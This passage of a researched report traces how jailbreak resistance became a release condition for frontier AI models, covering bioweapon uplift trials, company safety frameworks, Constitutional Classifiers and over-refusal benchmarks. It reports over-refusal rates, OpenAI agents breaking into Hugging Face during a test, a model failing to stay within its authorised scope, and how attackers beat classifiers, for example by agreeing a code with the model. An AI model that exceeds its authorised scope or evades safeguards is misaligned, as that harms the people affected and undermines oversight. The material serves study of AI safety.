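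Until the Commerce Department set a more precise test, the order used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The lower threshold was meant for biological design tools, which are specialised systems that predict or design molecules. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that someone could use these tools to design new pathogens or toxins, or to alter a genetic sequence so that screening does not detect it. The tools are usually much smaller than chatbots, so a single threshold would have missed them. Jailbreak research also largely does not apply to them, because they output sequences or structures and do not hold the kind of conversation in which a chatbot learns to refuse.

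The order also assigned work to federal agencies. The Energy Department was to build tools for detecting nuclear, biological and chemical dangers in models' output, and to develop guardrails against them. The Homeland Security Department had 180 days to assess how AI could help people make such weapons, especially biological ones, and the Defense Department was to pay for a study of AI and biosecurity by the National Academies. These projects are clearly tied to policy demand, since the order named each task and the agency responsible. However, few of them aimed to make models harder to jailbreak, as most were about measuring danger.

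### Testing the premise

The case for these measures depended on how much chatbots help would-be attackers beyond ordinary sources of information, and nobody had properly measured this "uplift". Casagrande admitted in December 2023 that no sufficiently large experiment had made the comparison. Three experiments have since made it for biological weapons planning or laboratory work, and all found smaller effects than the 2023 demonstrations had implied.

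*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported RAND's experiment, in which fifteen teams of three people played groups such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction and planned a biological attack on paper. They had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Four teams used only the internet, while eleven also had one of two chatbots and some advice on jailbreaking it. Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for its biology and for its practical organisation. RAND combined the two scores using a geometric mean, so that a high score on one could not make up for a very low score on the other. For example, a plan scoring 1 for biology and 9 for organisation gets 3, whereas an ordinary average would give 5.

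The plans made with chatbots were not significantly more viable. But with only four teams for comparison, RAND could have detected only a large effect, and Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot. Casagrande, whose firm had collaborated on the experiment, had told senators a month earlier that teams with chatbots planned the operational side significantly better but did no better on the science. Both accounts could be true, since RAND's headline result combined the operational and scientific sides. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had claimed too much by announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when the teams had only written plans. The experiment used models from summer 2023, so its results are almost no guide to those on sale now.

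OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, described a larger experiment. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students with at least one university biology course answered five questions, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse, while the students used a version with its ordinary safeguards. Graders scored the answers out of 10 for accuracy without knowing which came from GPT-4 users. GPT-4 raised the average by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

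Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI noted that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. Still, the company read the results as a sign that GPT-4 might help experts somewhat. The difference between the groups could mean that safeguards reduced the help students got, or that experts knew better how to use the model, and the study's design makes it impossible to tell which. OpenAI also found that step-by-step protocols for quite dangerous pathogens were easier to find online than it had expected. This reduces how much a chatbot adds, but the availability of the protocols is itself worrying. Participants had five hours each, GPT-4 had no tools such as web browsing, and the study, like RAND's, assessed only written answers.

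The third experiment took place in a laboratory, where an attacker would eventually have to work. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. They had a well-equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off.

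Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). AI helped most with growing cells, where 69% of the people using it succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The models were much less useful for assembling DNA, because they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, and the AI users' confidence in their chatbots fell over the weeks.

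So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none. How worrying an increase of that size is depends on how many people try to make such weapons and how close they already come, neither of which the trial could measure.

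Amodei had estimated that AI would take two to three years to fill in all the missing pieces, and this trial began just under two years after his testimony. The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 were far from doing so for a beginner. But Amodei's window ran until mid-2026, and developers have released much stronger models since the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warned against using their figures as a worst-case estimate for the best models. Their participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made the task easier than the real one. However, 40% of the AI users never uploaded a photograph to a model, so a more skilful user might have got more help.

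AI has a much larger effect when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. With 2025 models, the beginners were about four times as accurate as without them, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better still on their own. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards. However, the test questions were not requests for a weapon, and a legitimate student might ask many of them.

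The gap between these two results probably reflects the difference between knowing a procedure and carrying it out. That difference also explains how people who tested chatbots in 2023 could honestly report alarming answers while the risk of an amateur attack stayed low. On this evidence, Washington was probably wrong if it believed that 2023 chatbots could guide an amateur through starting a pandemic. It had better reason to ask for tests, since the models were improving quickly and nobody knew how capable they would be in two years. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

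### What became of the promises

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. His administration also cut the White House's biological security staff, which had numbered as many as 30 by the end of Biden's term, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The companies' work continued after the revocation. Federal demand was clearly not necessary by then, though it may have helped start work that companies later continued for their own reasons. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter safety rating, partly because its own trials suggested that the model could help novices acquire biological weapons. It was acting under a safety framework it had written itself. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body the companies had set up in 2023, helped pay for the laboratory trial that summer.

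A cyber threat revived Washington's interest in 2026. In June, Trump signed an order for voluntary testing of new models after Anthropic's Mythos Preview proved able to find and exploit software flaws (NHPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). By August the White House was also strengthening its defences against biological attack, and officials increasingly feared that AI would make deadly pathogens easier to create.

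On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Every company except xAI had joined one of the 2023 sets of commitments. Those commitments had companies hire outside testers but did not assign anyone to check whether the companies kept their promises, so the auditor is new. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

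## How did jailbreak resistance become a condition for releasing a model?

In 2023 companies promised the White House that they would test new models for dangerous abilities, but they did not promise to hold back a model that had them. The leading developers added that promise themselves between September 2023 and May 2024, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework that made the release of a dangerous model depend on safeguards that could contain it. Companies had been used to patching jailbreaks after a launch, but now a reliable jailbreak could delay the launch. The condition first affected real products in 2025. Its main weakness is that the companies write it, judge whether they have met it, and can change it, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

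### From a dangerous capability to a blocked release

The reasoning is easiest to follow in the policy that Anthropic was using when the condition first applied. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. For biological weapons, it worked like this:

1. Anthropic set a capability threshold. A model would cross it by being able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make and use such a weapon.
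2. Before release, staff tested the model and had to make a positive case that it was well short of the threshold. If they could not, they treated it as having crossed.
3. A model over the threshold needed stronger safeguards, which had to withstand intensive red-teaming before Anthropic offered the model to the general public. For trusted users, access controls and monitoring were enough.
4. If Anthropic could not provide adequate safeguards, it would pause.

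The red-teaming was essential because refusals offer little protection if users can bypass them. Anthropic's main fear about biological weapons was that many people would use a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the model, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A single technique posted online could undo the safeguards for everyone who copied it. It was therefore no longer enough for the company to show that a model refused dangerous requests without also showing that the refusals were hard to get around.

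ChatGPT stayed in public use while jailbreaks such as DAN circulated. Under a safety framework, a company has to fix such weaknesses before it releases a model, so robustness research became part of the launch schedule. A model that might be dangerous also needs the same safeguards as one that certainly is, so the company has to start building them before it knows whether it will need them.

Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan for the safeguards that its policy would require at the next level. Its teams were already building these safeguards, and the company first used them seven months later. Anthropic also credits the policy with being a "forcing function" for work that is hard to prioritise and can conflict with commercial aims. Anthropic has an interest in praising its own rules, but its stated reason is consistent with the dates and the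 type of work. This is better evidence that a demand caused research than most of what is available for 2023.

### The three frameworks compared

Anthropic published its policy first, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind (2024) with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Its entries on Google's evidence and decision-making come from ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

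| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Separate thresholds for known kinds of chemical and biological weapon, new kinds, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a severe risk |
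| Required safeguard evidence | For known weapons, a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably get around the safeguards (Anthropic expects to meet this but does not guarantee it) | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment; at Critical, safeguards during development too | A documented safety case, meaning a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy |
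| Who decides | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group and under the oversight of a board committee | A designated internal governance body |

Anthropic is the most explicit of the three about jailbreaks, and it matches its safeguards to the strength of the attacker. For known kinds of weapon, the safeguards should stop individuals and fairly small teams. Designing a new kind currently takes one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. If a model could replace that specialist, the safeguards should hold against a team with millions of dollars and recent doctorates from top universities. If a model could do the work of a large research team, they should hold even against the most powerful states.

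However, these are Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, and it promises less itself. For new kinds of weapon, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its 2025 safeguards to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on the threat. A well-funded team is much harder to stop than the amateurs those safeguards were designed for, so the plan could fall well short of the recommendation.

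### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies agreed to the same basic approach at a summit in Seoul. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and explain how they would keep their models within them. They would not develop or deploy a model that they could not keep within those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and more companies joined before then.

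*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, later listed twelve developers with published policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs before the Seoul summit, so the summit spread a practice they had started. The other nine, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, published theirs afterwards. The summit plausibly led most of these nine to publish, because they had promised a particular document by a particular date.

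It is much less clear that the commitments led these companies to do more work on jailbreaks, since publishing a framework is far easier than meeting one. An earlier voluntary promise also gave some reason for doubt. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. When the magazine asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

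### Biology: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for the stricter set of safeguards. It could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold for biological weapons. Under its own rules, this was sufficient reason to apply ASL-3, even though it had not established that the model crossed the threshold.

The plan of October 2024 had four layers, so that one might catch what another missed. The first, access controls, gave vetted partners tiered access. The second used safety classifiers to check prompts and replies in real time, scoring each reply as the model wrote it so that users did not have to wait. The third was slower monitoring, in which a model that needed little compute might scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model. The fourth was a procedure for finding new jailbreaks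 and retraining the classifiers against them.

To show that the safeguards worked, Anthropic cited its classifiers, developed from its Constitutional Classifiers research, and the results of red-teaming and a bug bounty that pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. It aimed to deny people extended, end-to-end help with a weapon, and to detect and fix jailbreaks soon after they appeared. It did not claim that nobody could get a forbidden answer. This is a lower standard than the worst-case reliability that Christiano had wanted in 2018, because even a filter that attackers can beat is useful if beating it takes long enough and the company notices.

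OpenAI faced the same decision two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI had already described safeguards for biology in June 2025, as its models neared the High threshold, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July, ChatGPT agent became the first model it treated as High in biology and chemistry. Like Anthropic, OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

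OpenAI gave similar evidence in the system card, the safety document it published with ChatGPT agent. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two stages of monitoring. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether the replies gave prohibited help. OpenAI also described red-teaming by staff and outsiders, and said it would act against the accounts of people who misused the model.

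Both companies thus added safeguards against a risk they only suspected. They could be cautious because few customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so blocking it loses little business. The same rule was harder to apply to cybersecurity.

### Cybersecurity: from High to Critical

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and this classification was also a precaution. The model's safeguards included refusal training, automated monitoring and tiered access for security professionals. Tiered access matters more in cybersecurity than in biology because so much of the knowledge is dual use.

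Seven months later OpenAI placed a model at the next level, Critical. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which was still in development, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

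OpenAI based its case for releasing Astra on its safeguards as well as its evaluations of the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, added protections against misuse, and set up monitoring that could interrupt unauthorised activity. OpenAI also acknowledged that its limits would block some legitimate work by people trying to fix security flaws, which made the drawback of over-refusal much clearer than it had been for biology.

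OpenAI also cited an incident from July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI said the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. This result is useful, but it concerns a single attack whose details OpenAI already had. No user had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident provides little evidence of how well the safeguards would resist a person with a new jailbreak.

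OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the company needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that each model must pass before employees can use it, and again before public release. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

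Jailbreaks do not seem to have caused most of these delays. OpenAI dates the stricter requirements to the Hugging Face incident, and Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Both problems concern what a model does on its own. The delays still show that a failed safety test can hold up a valuable product, which makes it more believable that a failed jailbreak test would too.

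### The revision of Anthropic's policy

The frameworks bind a company only until it changes them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it believes the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to doing the latter alone.

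Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The main reason the policy gives for the retreat is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

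Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it is clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections match theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

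The immediate loss for jailbreak resistance is small, because Anthropic still says it will keep safeguards at least as robust as those of 2025. But it gave up its promise to stop if a more dangerous model needed safeguards the company could not build. That is a serious loss, because the promise would have mattered most in that situation.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible scaling policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This answers the charge of bad faith fairly well, but he also largely concedes the critics' point that the earlier promise was less binding than it looked.

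Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the biological danger came from large numbers of users. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell whether the analysis or the approaching launch prompted the change.

OpenAI has also changed its rules. In 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing. In August 2026, two weeks before it designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that defined the term. The Financial Times had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI says the team still exists,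 according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

To address such worries, Anthropic requires board approval for any revision and publishes each new version with a list of changes. The company can still weaken a rule, but having to do so publicly makes it more embarrassing.

### Who checks the evidence?

A company also judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. The Michael Dukakis Institute objected that OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold, designed the scale and did the assessment itself, though it thought the company had disclosed "unusually well". An outside critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, likewise welcomed parts of Google's latest version but found that it still relied on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

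Anthropic now provides for more outside checks than its original policy did, but they have gaps. It must get outside review of a risk report only if the report both covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves important information out of the public version. A model that has crossed only the threshold for biological weapons therefore doesn't require a review, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can ask for one. A separate yearly outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards worked.

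Bug bounties are a partial answer, because outsiders make the attacks even if the company runs the programme. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached that goal in October with an automated system, almost three months early. If so, Anthropic needs bug bounties less and can test its safeguards much more often. But it designed the comparison and judged the result itself, so outsiders must take this claim on trust too.

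Vague thresholds make it harder to check a company's claim that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards still set no level of assurance. Without one, a company could call its safeguards sufficient whether a skilled attacker needed an hour or a month to beat them.

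Anthropic admits that it cannot yet say in advance which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It argues that fixed tests quickly go out of date and can miss new dangers. This argument has some merit, since a test written for the chatbots of 2023 would be a poor way to assess Astra.

In the first cases, the companies responded to vagueness by being more careful, but a company need not do so. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, although it said that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, but the decision shows how much depends on the company's judgement when the evidence is unclear.

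Anthropic's chief executive now wants governments to take over part of that judgement. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic has voluntarily let such evaluators in, and they have already begun work.

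## Are jailbreak defences meant to protect a brand or prevent a catastrophe?

Companies want jailbreak defences both to protect their brand and to prevent catastrophes, and they have come to use different defences for each. Refusal training covers a long list of topics, from slurs to shoplifting, and an occasional failure usually does little damage. The safeguards that safety frameworks require cover only a few topics, such as biological weapons, but they have to withstand people who spend days trying to beat them. How easily a chatbot can be tricked into swearing may therefore be a poor guide to how well it protects information about nerve agents.

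### Two kinds of failure

| | Protecting the brand | Preventing a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Many, including insults, sex, drugs and petty crime | A few, mainly weapons that could kill large numbers of people |
| Person to stop | A curious or mischievous user | A skilled and determined attacker, or a novice who copies that attacker's jailbreak |
| Failure that matters | An offensive reply that many people see | Reliable, detailed help with most steps of making a weapon |
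| Tolerable failure | An occasional bad reply | An isolated or vague answer, but not a universal jailbreak |
| Usual design | Refusal training and quick patches | Refusal training plus specialised classifiers, monitoring and access limits |

The second column follows the reasoning in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's main paper on the subject. The paper argues that a chatbot would give a non-expert significant help with a weapon only if it gave detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of their questions, and if those answers were reliable, since a novice cannot check them. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions, so Anthropic concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks.

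Sharma and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a simple model of a project in which every step must succeed. Someone with an unrestricted chatbot has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the safeguards, they get a full answer for 60% of the steps and a partial answer for the rest, which lowers their chance of completing those steps to 50%. Their average chance per step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. Over 50 steps, the safeguards reduce the chance of finishing from about 1 in 13 to about 1 in 470,000, but over five steps they reduce it only from 77% to 27%.

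The model probably exaggerates the protection, because a real attacker can ask follow-up questions and recover from mistakes. But it explains why a filter that misses some harmful requests can be worth having against a long scientific project and nearly useless against a scam that needs one good email. Many real crimes are similarly short, and they fit neither column of the table well.

Tests suggest that companies put more effort into preventing jailbreaks on catastrophic topics. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a UK AI Security Institute researcher, reported that jailbreaking a model took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content (Davies, 2025). The distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks has also become politically important. In June 2026, after a jailbreak led the US government to order Anthropic to suspend access to two models, the company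 described the jailbreak as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026).

### Measuring over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests how often models refuse harmless requests. It contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as where to buy a can of Coke or the best way to gut a fish. It also contains 200 similar questions that a model should usually refuse, so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) with one about killing a person.

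Meta's Llama 2, with the instructions Meta originally supplied, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It would not explain how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions and partly refused 2%, and it refused all but one of the unsafe questions. A model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also answered very dangerous ones. Röttger and colleagues thought the models were reacting to particular words and missing what the sentence meant.

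Both companies responded to criticism, but in opposite directions. Meta dropped the instructions after an early version of the study and other complaints. Dropping them cut Llama 2's full refusals to 14%. After the researchers told Mistral about its model's unsafe answers, the company produced a version with a safety instruction, which fully refused 9.6% of the safe questions, up from 0.8%.

XSTest soon became too easy for the best models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, replaced handwritten questions with an automated process:

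1. A language model with few restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
2. The same model rewrote each request into five harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal.
3. Three other models voted on whether each new request was safe, and the researchers kept those that a majority approved.

This produced 80,000 prompts, of which Claude 2.1 refused 73% and an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49%. The researchers also tested 32 models on about 1,000 of the most difficult prompts and on a set of truly harmful requests. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude models were the safest but refused the largest number of harmless requests, while Mistral's accepted most requests of either kind.

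Cui and colleagues deliberately looked for prompts that cause refusals, so these rates do not reflect ordinary use. The trade-off is also not fixed, since newer models usually refused fewer harmless requests than their predecessors. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extended the method to multi-turn conversations, where a model may fail to use earlier context that makes a request harmless.

Most of these prompts concern everyday topics, so they reveal more about brand protection than about weapons. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested dangerous subjects more directly. Specialists wrote 500 jailbreak prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same subject. In one pair, the jailbreak prompt asked for a plan of a famous 1950 robbery, updated to defeat modern security systems, and the harmless prompt asked about the robbery's history.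 The researchers scored both risk and over-refusal from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Model | Risk | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

OpenAI's o1 was slightly less safe than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but refused far fewer harmless prompts, so some companies were evidently managing the trade-off between safety and over-refusal better than others. Both models are now old.

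Commercial pressure tends to reduce over-refusal. Users notice a needless refusal at once and can take the same question to a competitor, but few will ever learn that a chatbot would have helped a terrorist. Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a lower over-refusal score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a much higher risk score. Competition could be expected to produce this change, but we can't tell from the scores why Anthropic made it. Meta's decision about Llama 2 is better evidence of outside pressure, because Röttger and colleagues report that it followed public criticism of the refusals.

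### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic responded to this trade-off by leaving Claude's general refusals unchanged and adding separate filters for the few topics that could lead to a catastrophe. These filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are trained from a written list of rules that Anthropic calls a constitution. Sharma and colleagues wrote that they did the work as part of the company's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is unusually direct evidence that a safety framework led to jailbreak research.

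The constitution Anthropic published concerns chemical weapons. It prohibits help with acquiring, producing or delivering the chemicals most tightly controlled under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A second list gives examples of content the classifier should let through. These include the chemistry of cooking and common medicines, but also counterfeiting money, phishing and planning an assassination. Anthropic did not want Claude to help with those last three, but it wanted this classifier to ignore them. It therefore built the distinction between catastrophic and ordinary harm into the training data.

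A language model without refusal training then writes requests and replies in every category. Anthropic translates and rewords these examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. It also adds harmless text collected from contractors. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real users to ask about it. Including examples of permitted content improved robustness by more than 40%, because a classifier that can recognise harmless chemistry can be stricter about the rest.

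The 2025 system used two classifiers. The input classifier checked the user's prompt and blocked prohibited requests. It also blocked attempts to agree on a code with the model, since a coded reply might get past the output classifier, which checked only the model's reply.

Chatbots display their replies as they write them, so checking a finished reply would be too late. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the reply.

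Training this classifier is awkward, because each example carries a single label for the whole reply while the classifier has to make an estimate at every token. Anthropic begins by comparing the label with each token's own estimate, which keeps the learning stable. It then shifts gradually towards the highest estimate so far, because in use one high estimate is enough to end the reply. If *s* is the estimate at the current token and *m* is the highest estimate up to that point, the score used in training is:

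(1 − ω) × *s* + ω × *m*

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Sharma and colleagues ran about 10,000 jailbreak attempts to check whether the system stopped replies early enough. In 117 of them (1.17%), the text a user would have seen before the cut-off already contained harmful information. The software around a classifier can also fail. During testing, a programming error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply, and for a time this looked like a universal jailbreak.

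### What the first version achieved

The paper's two best-known results come from different systems. One was a prototype that people spent two months trying to jailbreak. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten prohibited questions, and 183 people made serious attempts, spending more than 3,000 hours by the company's estimate. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product.

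The second system was practical to deploy. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and requiring 23.7% more computing. But the human attackers in the paper had not targeted this system, so their failure to break the prototype was only indirect evidence that it would resist them.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying. For five days, nobody got the system to answer all eight test questions. Four participants then succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The attackers had some advantages over a real criminal, since an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed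 enough and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the contest. Still, a defence meant to prevent a catastrophe has to assume that somebody will be this persistent.

The added refusal rate of 0.38% sounds tiny, but it applies to a great many people. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million harmless conversations a day:

10,000,000 × 0.0038 = 38,000 harmless conversations blocked each day

Now suppose that it also receives ten serious attempts to make a weapon, and that the classifiers stop 95% of them. The company would block about 4,000 harmless conversations for every attack it stopped. That may be justified to prevent mass murder, but it would be unreasonable if the filters only prevented rude poems. This is the main reason to limit the strictest filters to a few topics.

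The figure of 38,000 is very uncertain because it rests on 19 extra refusals in Anthropic's sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase the company did not find statistically significant. Among harmless user questions about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that Claude itself had not refused, about nine times the overall rate. They wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult, graduate-level chemistry test questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set.

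A professional chemist could reasonably object that such a system works best for people who know the least chemistry. Sharma and colleagues replied, in effect, that the classifiers were not yet good enough at chemistry. They expected the problem to shrink because larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. That is encouraging, but it does little for chemists whose work the filter interrupts today.

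### The 2026 successor

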